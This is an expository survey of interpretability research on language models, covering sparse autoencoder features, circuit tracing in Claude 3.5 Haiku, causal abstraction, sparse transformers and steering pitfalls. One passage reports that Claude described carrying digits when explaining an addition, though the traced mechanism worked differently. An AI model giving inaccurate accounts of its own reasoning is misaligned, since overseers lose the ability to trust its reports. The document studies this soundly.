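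Several research groups had applied a more ambitious label, "reasoning features", to features that were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether many of these features responded to words common in such solutions, such as "wait" and "therefore". They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidates, depending on the combination.

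A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features examined. Some, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay", contained no reasoning but activated the feature. Others kept the meaning of a piece of reasoning but reworded it so that the activation dropped. No feature passed all the tests.

The sparsity penalty may help to explain this. Ma and colleagues write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

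h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector of average squared length 1 that stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. Its strength is spread over many directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. With a penalty of λ, the best code reduces each entry by λ/2 and sets any entry smaller than that to zero.

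With a = 1, b = 3, 900 other directions and λ = 0.4, the cue's entry falls from 1 to 0.8. The other entries are typically about 0.1, so about 95 percent of them become zero. The varying part starts with nine times the cue's squared length, but the code keeps only about 1 percent of that, even though the dictionary contains every direction it needs. The calculation shows why cues have an advantage. It doesn't prove that cues account for every supposed reasoning feature, because a real SAE learns its own directions.

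The inserted tokens provide better evidence than the search for counterexamples, because they show how many candidates respond to a few words. A determined search will find exceptions to almost any label, including the successful coffee label, which missed "ristretto". One exception shows that a label is not exact, but researchers need a failure rate to decide whether the label is still useful. Neither experiment rules out that a group of features represents reasoning together.

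### What goes in and what comes out

A label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may not describe the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it shared no simple pattern. A labeller given only those texts has to guess what the model would write next.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote labels from a feature's effects instead. Their simpler method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a language model writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the tokens whose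 scores change most.

One feature was active on text about business competition, but it promoted the concept of war in the output. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers tested each kind of label on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and two more sets, each with a different random feature amplified. A judge then picked the set that best matched the label. Input-based labels generally did better on the first test and output-based labels on the second. With one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge chose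 correctly for 49 percent of input-based labels and 57 percent of labels from the simpler output method, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed the tests. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and unrelated for 13 percent. For the rest, the output-based label was more general or described a different aspect of the feature. In the unrelated cases, a researcher with only one label would have had no reason to suspect it was incomplete.

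Output-based labels can help with features that never activate in the sample texts, where input-based labelling has no examples to use. Prompts written from these labels activated 576 of 1,850 such features. But the labels capture only effects that show up as particular words, and the simpler method works poorly in early layers. Which kind of label is better depends on whether someone wants to monitor the model, which requires knowing what activates a feature, or steer it, which requires knowing the feature's effect.

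### One label for many features

A true label may fit many other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, at 18 places in the models.

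McCann measured how much uncertainty about a feature's identity remains after someone reads its label:

Σ (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that share label a. A label used only once contributes nothing, because it identifies its feature completely. The total was 2.85 bits, which is like choosing among about seven features. "Plural nouns" contributed 0.93 bits, about a third of the total.

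The 82.1 percent figure probably overstates the problem for whole dictionaries. Most of the common labels in this collection are about singular and plural forms or words such as "she" and "he", so the experts were labelling many closely related features. They also wrote notes on some features, for example that one was active on plural nouns in algebra, and researchers lose this information if they keep only the short label.

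Ordinary scoring doesn't detect this problem because it tests each feature separately. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score, however different they are elsewhere. McCann proposes testing a label against similar features. To test the label "cafés and coffee culture", a researcher would collect passages that activate the feature with that label but not the general coffee feature, and passages that activate only the general one. A scoring model would get the label and one passage of each kind, and pick the passage that fits the label better. A label that fitted both features equally well would score about 50 percent, the same as guessing. McCann has not run this test, but the Ronge team's comparison of five coffee features is a small version of it.

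Better labels can reduce the overlap. He and colleagues took 2,000 features from one Llama layer and measured how often features with very different directions had similar labels. The rate was 15.9 percent for the default labels, 6.7 percent for Claude's and 3.7 percent for those from the trained labeller. The default labels described two of these features as technical terms related to web development and to databases. The new ones described the first as code for laying out web pages and the second as code that sets up a database and fills it with initial data.

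## Whether features add up to a mechanism

Even if every feature had a correct label, we would not know how the features work together to produce an answer. Suppose features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals are all active when a model answers "Austin". The model may have worked out the state and then its capital. Or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", in which case the Texas feature played no part. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such unused information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses it.

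Switching off single features can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Birds stop singing normally when researchers briefly silence the region, but recover after permanent damage, because sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that depend on the region. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss. To describe a mechanism, researchers therefore need to trace the connections between parts as well as test the parts one at a time.

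### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic has made the best-known attempt to trace these connections in a commercial model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces diagrams called attribution graphs.

The first step is to build a stand-in for part of the model. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, whose neurons process each token separately. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the feed-forward blocks. An ordinary transcoder imitates one block, but a feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The imitation of the block in layer n is

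ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features in layer k, and the columns of Dₖₙ are the directions those features add at layer n. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and its reconstruction error was about 22 percent.

When the stand-in replaced every feed-forward block, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The team used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers process them.

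A stand-in that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the second step corrects it for the prompt being studied. The researchers run the original model, record what the stand-in misses at each layer and token, and add it back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens, at their values from that run, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.

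The corrected stand-in matches the original model exactly on that prompt. Shi and colleagues explain that this is because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Even a transcoder with no features would match exactly, since the error terms would supply everything, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The third step is to compute how much each feature influences each later one. With attention fixed, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

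A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active, is the sum of these influences. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature gets 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.4 directly from a Dallas feature and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 3.0. Halving the Texas feature's activation should reduce the total to 2.25.

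Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the fourth step is to prune the graph. The researchers remove the signs from the influences and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They then add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on. In the invented example, Texas supplies half of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 40 percent of the input to the output "Austin", the path from Texas to the output through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Removing the nodes with little total influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so researchers combine related features by hand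 into groups such as "Texas".

The last step is to test the graph on the original model, because so far it describes only the stand-in. The researchers suppress or amplify a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat the computed connections as a way to select candidates that researchers then have to test.

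### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. Together these activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also included a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seemed to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

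The team then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

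In the most direct test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap would not be expected to produce California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The result does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Similar swaps with places that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, possibly because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

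Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer will necessarily respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

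### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same team traced how Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another computed the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave the answer, 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, u(a) + v(b). The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

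u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = u(1) + v(3) + u(2) + v(4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input is positive for both, so its input must also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A single step from the two numbers therefore cannot produce a feature that is active on every pair that sums to 5 and on no other pair.

Interventions mostly supported the two-pathway account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

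When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers traced the answer 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A carrying procedure could exist in the part of the model they did not trace, but the interventions show that the answer depends on the pathways they found.

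The 6-and-9 feature was also active outside arithmetic. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the correct year, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. A mechanism that explains both sums and citations is more convincing than one that fits a single prompt.

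### What the graphs leave out

Dallas and addition are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues give examples of what is missing:

| Missing from the graph | Example |
|---|---|
| Why attention moves information from one token and not another | After an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally", the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it. |
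| Whatever the stand-in fails to reconstruct | The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. |
| Features that are inactive | Haiku can name Michael Jordan's sport partly because features for known names suppress its "can't answer" features. By default, the graph does not include the suppressed features. |
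| General concepts that the transcoder has split up | Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. |
| What happens on other prompts | The transcoder's general connections link many features that are never active together, which makes the connections hard to interpret. |

The missing explanation of attention is especially serious because attention often performs the key part of the computation. When the model was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features marking B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

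The team also measured how well the graphs predict the original model's response to interventions. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the stand-in's activations shifted in roughly the same direction as the model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The predictions got much worse over many layers, especially for the size of the effect, so a graph is more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

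Making a graph simpler can also make it less faithful. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for the city and the country repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction. If the features in the original model do strengthen each other repeatedly, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

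Circuits made from SAE features have a similar problem. Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits, which also include error terms, aim to explain a model's performance on a whole task instead of one prompt. Researchers score such a circuit's faithfulness by holding everything outside it at average values and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Shi and colleagues report that the circuits small enough for Marks's team to interpret scored only 0.21. Removing the error terms for activations passing between layers severely disrupted the model, so the understandable part of the circuit depended on error terms that nobody had explained.

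Anthropic has since changed its priorities, but researchers have also used circuit tracing on open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied it to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Computing a graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to a Gemma model that also handles images, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph.

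### Testing a proposed algorithm

The California swap was an informal version of a test called causal abstraction. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which set out the framework, the central requirement is that the algorithm and the network behave alike under such changes, not just on ordinary inputs.

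Consider the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". One possible algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs a second prompt in which Tom and Anna find a coin and Tom, the first person named, gives it away. The researcher then copies the activations in the part of the network matched to the variable from the second run into the first. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer "Kristi". If it answers "Anna", the copied activations carried a name rather than the giver's position.

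Researchers repeat this with many pairs of prompts and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If it does so in 920 of 1,000 swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is 92 percent.

A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers usually allow a mapping φ that converts the network's activations into new coordinates. They swap one block of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

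h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the chosen block taken from φ(h₂))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs. With no conversion, each block is a set of neurons. A linear φ rotates the coordinates so that a block can be a set of directions. Researchers often train φ to make the swaps succeed as often as possible and take a high score as evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### When every algorithm fits

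*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this evidence is worthless if φ can be any reversible mapping, because every algorithm that solves a task then fits every network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

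If no two inputs share an activation, the activations determine the value of every variable in any algorithm run on those inputs. A complicated enough mapping φ can put these values into separate blocks. After a block is swapped, converting back can produce whatever activation makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network itself may work in a completely different way.

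Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, testing an algorithm much like the one for Juana and Kristi on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a powerful non-linear mapping, the model's output after a swap matched the algorithm's 100 percent of the time, even in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect agreement at every stage of the model's training.

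In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, however, one algorithm reached only about 50 percent agreement even with the non-linear mapping, apparently because the mapping was not powerful enough. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem earlier in philosophy. They argued that almost any object implements almost any program if any correspondence between physical states and computational states counts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that every network implements every algorithm if the mappings between them are completely unconstrained. It considers ruling out contrived mappings, for example by requiring the parts they pick out to be natural in some sense.

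Restricting φ to linear mappings makes the test more informative. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to perfect agreement only after training, when the model could do the task. But the restriction assumes the model stores the relevant information linearly, and it may store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) approaches the problem by examining when separate blocks of learned coordinates correspond to separate variables.

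Researchers can still compare a mapping's score with its score on an untrained copy of the network, and test the mapping on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Ordinary held-out prompts are not enough, since the perfect scores on random networks came from a held-out test set. Even a restricted mapping can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines causal abstraction tests that succeed through spurious pathways.

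The objection is weaker against the Dallas experiment, because the transcoder was trained to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, not to make the swap succeed. The researchers did choose how strongly to intervene and at which layers, which gave them some freedom to find a version that worked, but far less than training a non-linear mapping would have.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

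Another way to reduce the number of possible explanations is to train a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

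The team tested 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

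The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Unlike an attribution graph, this account has no error terms and explains what the attention head does.

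Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. The researchers used this to work out how to make the model fail. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. If the list with two grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unseen error supports the explanation more strongly than fitting the original examples does.

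Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple. Some nodes in the more complex circuits still served several functions. The researchers also acknowledge that holding the rest of the network at average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so the team does not expect them to match the most advanced models. It therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a smaller effect. The results are preliminary, and the bridges are a kind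 of sparse autoencoder, so the translation could introduce errors.

Follow-up work in 2026 has studied small models more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes sparse networks as a controlled setting for testing interpretability methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues expect that even if the method worked on more capable models, the circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and people might need AI systems to understand them.

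## What successful steering proves

Researchers often use steering to check a feature's label. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, quoted by Ronge and colleagues, wrote that they had turned features up and down to see whether a model's outputs changed "in intuitive ways". Turning up a feature labeled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a test of social bias.

Steering is a good check on a feature's label because the labelling model is usually given only texts that activate the feature, so the label has not been fitted to the feature's effect on the output. If steering with a feature labelled "coffee" makes a model write about coffee on prompt after prompt, coincidence is a poor explanation, because the model could have written about thousands of other subjects. A hidden common cause can't explain the match either, because the researcher set the feature's value.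 The feature therefore makes a difference to whether the model writes about coffee, as Woodward's account of explanation requires.

If a model writes about coffee when a researcher turns up an inactive feature, this shows only how the model responds to a value the researcher supplied. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model also uses the feature to write about coffee when nobody is steering it, but the feature may have contributed nothing to any answer the model gave on its own.

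### Making a difference and having a role

An intervention can have a real effect and still suggest the wrong role for the part it changes. In the zebra finch example from Hu and colleagues, briefly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song, even though they could recover the song without that region. Steering resembles the brief silencing because it suddenly changes one part of the model, while the other parts keep the weights they learned when that part worked normally.

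Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose a feature normally adds 2 to the model's score for "coffee", and a later attention head compensates by adding 1.5 when the feature is missing. Switching off the feature then lowers the score by only 0.5. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies from one input to another, so averaging over many prompts won't correct for it.

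Even an accurately measured steering effect can be consistent with several accounts of what a feature does. A feature that makes "coffee" more likely might stand for the drink, promote the letters "coff", or repeat whichever hot drink the text mentioned last. Turning it up after "She ordered a" could produce "coffee" in all three cases. After "She ordered tea, and then another", a feature that repeats the last drink should produce "tea". In a Japanese text, a feature that promotes "coff" should have little effect. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part of the model supposedly performs, then predicting where its effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

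### Separating the edit from the reconstruction error

If a researcher steers by sending a rebuilt activation to the next layer, the output may change simply because the reconstruction error is missing. With e for that error, the original activation is

h = b + Dz + e

Changing the code from z to z′ and sending on the reconstruction therefore gives

b + Dz′ = h + D(z′ − z) − e

Adding e back gives the clean edit, which makes only the intended change:

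h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), where the first number represents information about coffee and the second represents that the text is in French. An SAE with only a coffee feature, pointing along (1, 0), reconstructs it as (3, 0). If a researcher raises the feature from 3 to 5 and passes the reconstruction to the next layer, that layer receives (5, 0). The model may switch to English, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the coffee feature affects the language of the reply. Adding the increase of 2 to the original activation instead gives (5, 1), which preserves the information that the text is in French.

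Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend exposing this problem with a null edit, which runs the whole procedure without changing the code. The clean edit then returns the original (3, 1), but passing on the reconstruction gives (3, 0), so any change in the output must come from the lost error.

The clean edit keeps e, so a model may still talk about coffee after researchers switch the coffee feature off, using information that the SAE missed.

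### Activations the model never produces

A clean edit can still create an activation that never occurs when the model runs normally. Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

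Smaller edits can also move activations outside the region a model naturally produces. Suppose all of a model's activations for one kind of text lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues proved that enough swaps of this kind will produce an activation outside the natural region, unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. They also tested three common methods on language models. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. One method only replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, without turning any feature up or down.

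An unnatural activation is often harmless, because later layers may ignore whatever is unusual about it. It can mislead researchers when it switches on something that is inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network with three ReLU units that answers A if the units' total is above zero and B otherwise. They took the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation, and added it to each B activation, which is a common way to steer. There were two inputs of each type:

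| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both B answers to A, but on the first B input it does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the answers could not notice this.

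Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.8 made the edited network give a third answer, C. The unedited network never gives C when the signal is that weak.

### A route the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can create a working route from two parts that do nothing in ordinary runs. They examine a method that copies one direction of an activation from a source run into a target run and leaves everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, the edited activation is

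h′ = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Consider a network whose activation has two numbers, (a, b), and whose output is b. On ordinary inputs, a varies but b is always 0. A researcher copies the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the source (1, 0) into the target (−1, 0). The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

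and the output rises from 0 to 1. Copying a alone would have done nothing, because the network ignores it. Copying b alone would have done nothing either, because b is 0 in both runs. The diagonal direction reads the difference in a and writes it into b, which is dormant: it could affect the output but normally never does. The diagonal would also pass a test of its label, since its activity follows a on ordinary inputs.

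The same thing can happen in a network that has a genuine route to the output. In Makelov and colleagues' example, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. Suppose a researcher takes the first two numbers from a run with x = 5 and copies their component along the diagonal (1, 1) into a run with x = 1. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. Copying the third number, which normally determines the output, would also give 5.

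Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. The model normally favors the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in the neurons of a feed-forward layer and the other in the activation that the layer passes on. They measured how much copying each direction reduced the logarithm of these odds. A reduction of 100 percent makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely.

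| Where the researchers copied | Everything there | The trained direction | The direction without the part that later steps ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Activation passed to the next layer | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction nearly halved the preference for it. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output on its own. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers. The researchers found effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned. The same search method that found this misleading direction also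 found an apparently genuine one in the activation passed to the next layer. Its effect hardly depended on a part that has no influence on its own, and other tests supported it.

### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method they developed. They reject the word "illusion" and think such directions reveal how a network spreads information across its neurons.

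They also show that removing the ignored part can make a genuine direction look false. In the three-number network, the ignored part of the third number's direction is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the misleading diagonal, so the genuine direction looks more doubtful. If a researcher stretches both remainders back to length 1, both outputs are 5, so neither version of the test can show which direction is genuine in this network.

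Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because copying the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, while their method had reached about 85 percent on a reasoning task in another model. They add that the logarithm of the odds can halve when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 started at odds of 33 to 1, and reducing the logarithm by 46.7 percent would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1.

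Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true mechanism to compare with. The feed-forward layer might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. If so, the edit would have separated them. They find it hard to believe that this happens in every layer between two parts that communicate, where they expect to find such directions.

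The reply gives good reason to distrust one test for dormant routes, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the feed-forward direction when nobody intervenes. An explanation of the model's ordinary answers would need to show that.

### Planting hidden routes on purpose

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines when edits work for the wrong reason. The researchers added hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After each edit, the researchers could switch the routes off and see whether the edit still worked.

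In one task, the model chose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers trained a direction to change the answer while the hidden routes were available. With three of the four kinds of route, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits got more than half of their effect from the hidden route. The training method favored any direction that changed the answer, and the planted route was often easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

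By two standard distance measures, these edits tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did on this task, though we might expect the opposite. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small change can tip the decision through a hidden route, while a genuine change often has to be larger. Keeping an edited activation close to the natural range therefore doesn't rule out a hidden route.

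A test of the later layers worked better. The researchers repeated each edit while holding later neurons within their ranges from ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. When hidden routes pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, hidden-route successes scored higher than genuine ones in 82 to 100 percent of comparisons. The test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

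Liu and Chen also applied this test to the models without planted routes. For common kinds of edit, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions.

The low figure for common edits is reassuring only about the most visible hidden routes. In models with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the visible cases but at most 2.6 percent of those with unusual combinations. The experiments also did not include SAE features.

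### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers have made a similar inference about where models store facts. They identify the part that seems to hold a fact, edit that part, and treat a successful edit as confirmation that the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful edit does not show whether editing another part would have worked as well or better. They found that a standard method of editing facts worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact.

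A successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stored a fact, because the edit can work by opening a dormant route through a layer that took no part in recalling the fact. One editing method changes the weights of a single feed-forward layer, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such a change is nearly equivalent to altering activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that does not affect later layers, the effect almost vanished. Opening a new route is not a flaw in an editing method, since the method's purpose is to change the model.

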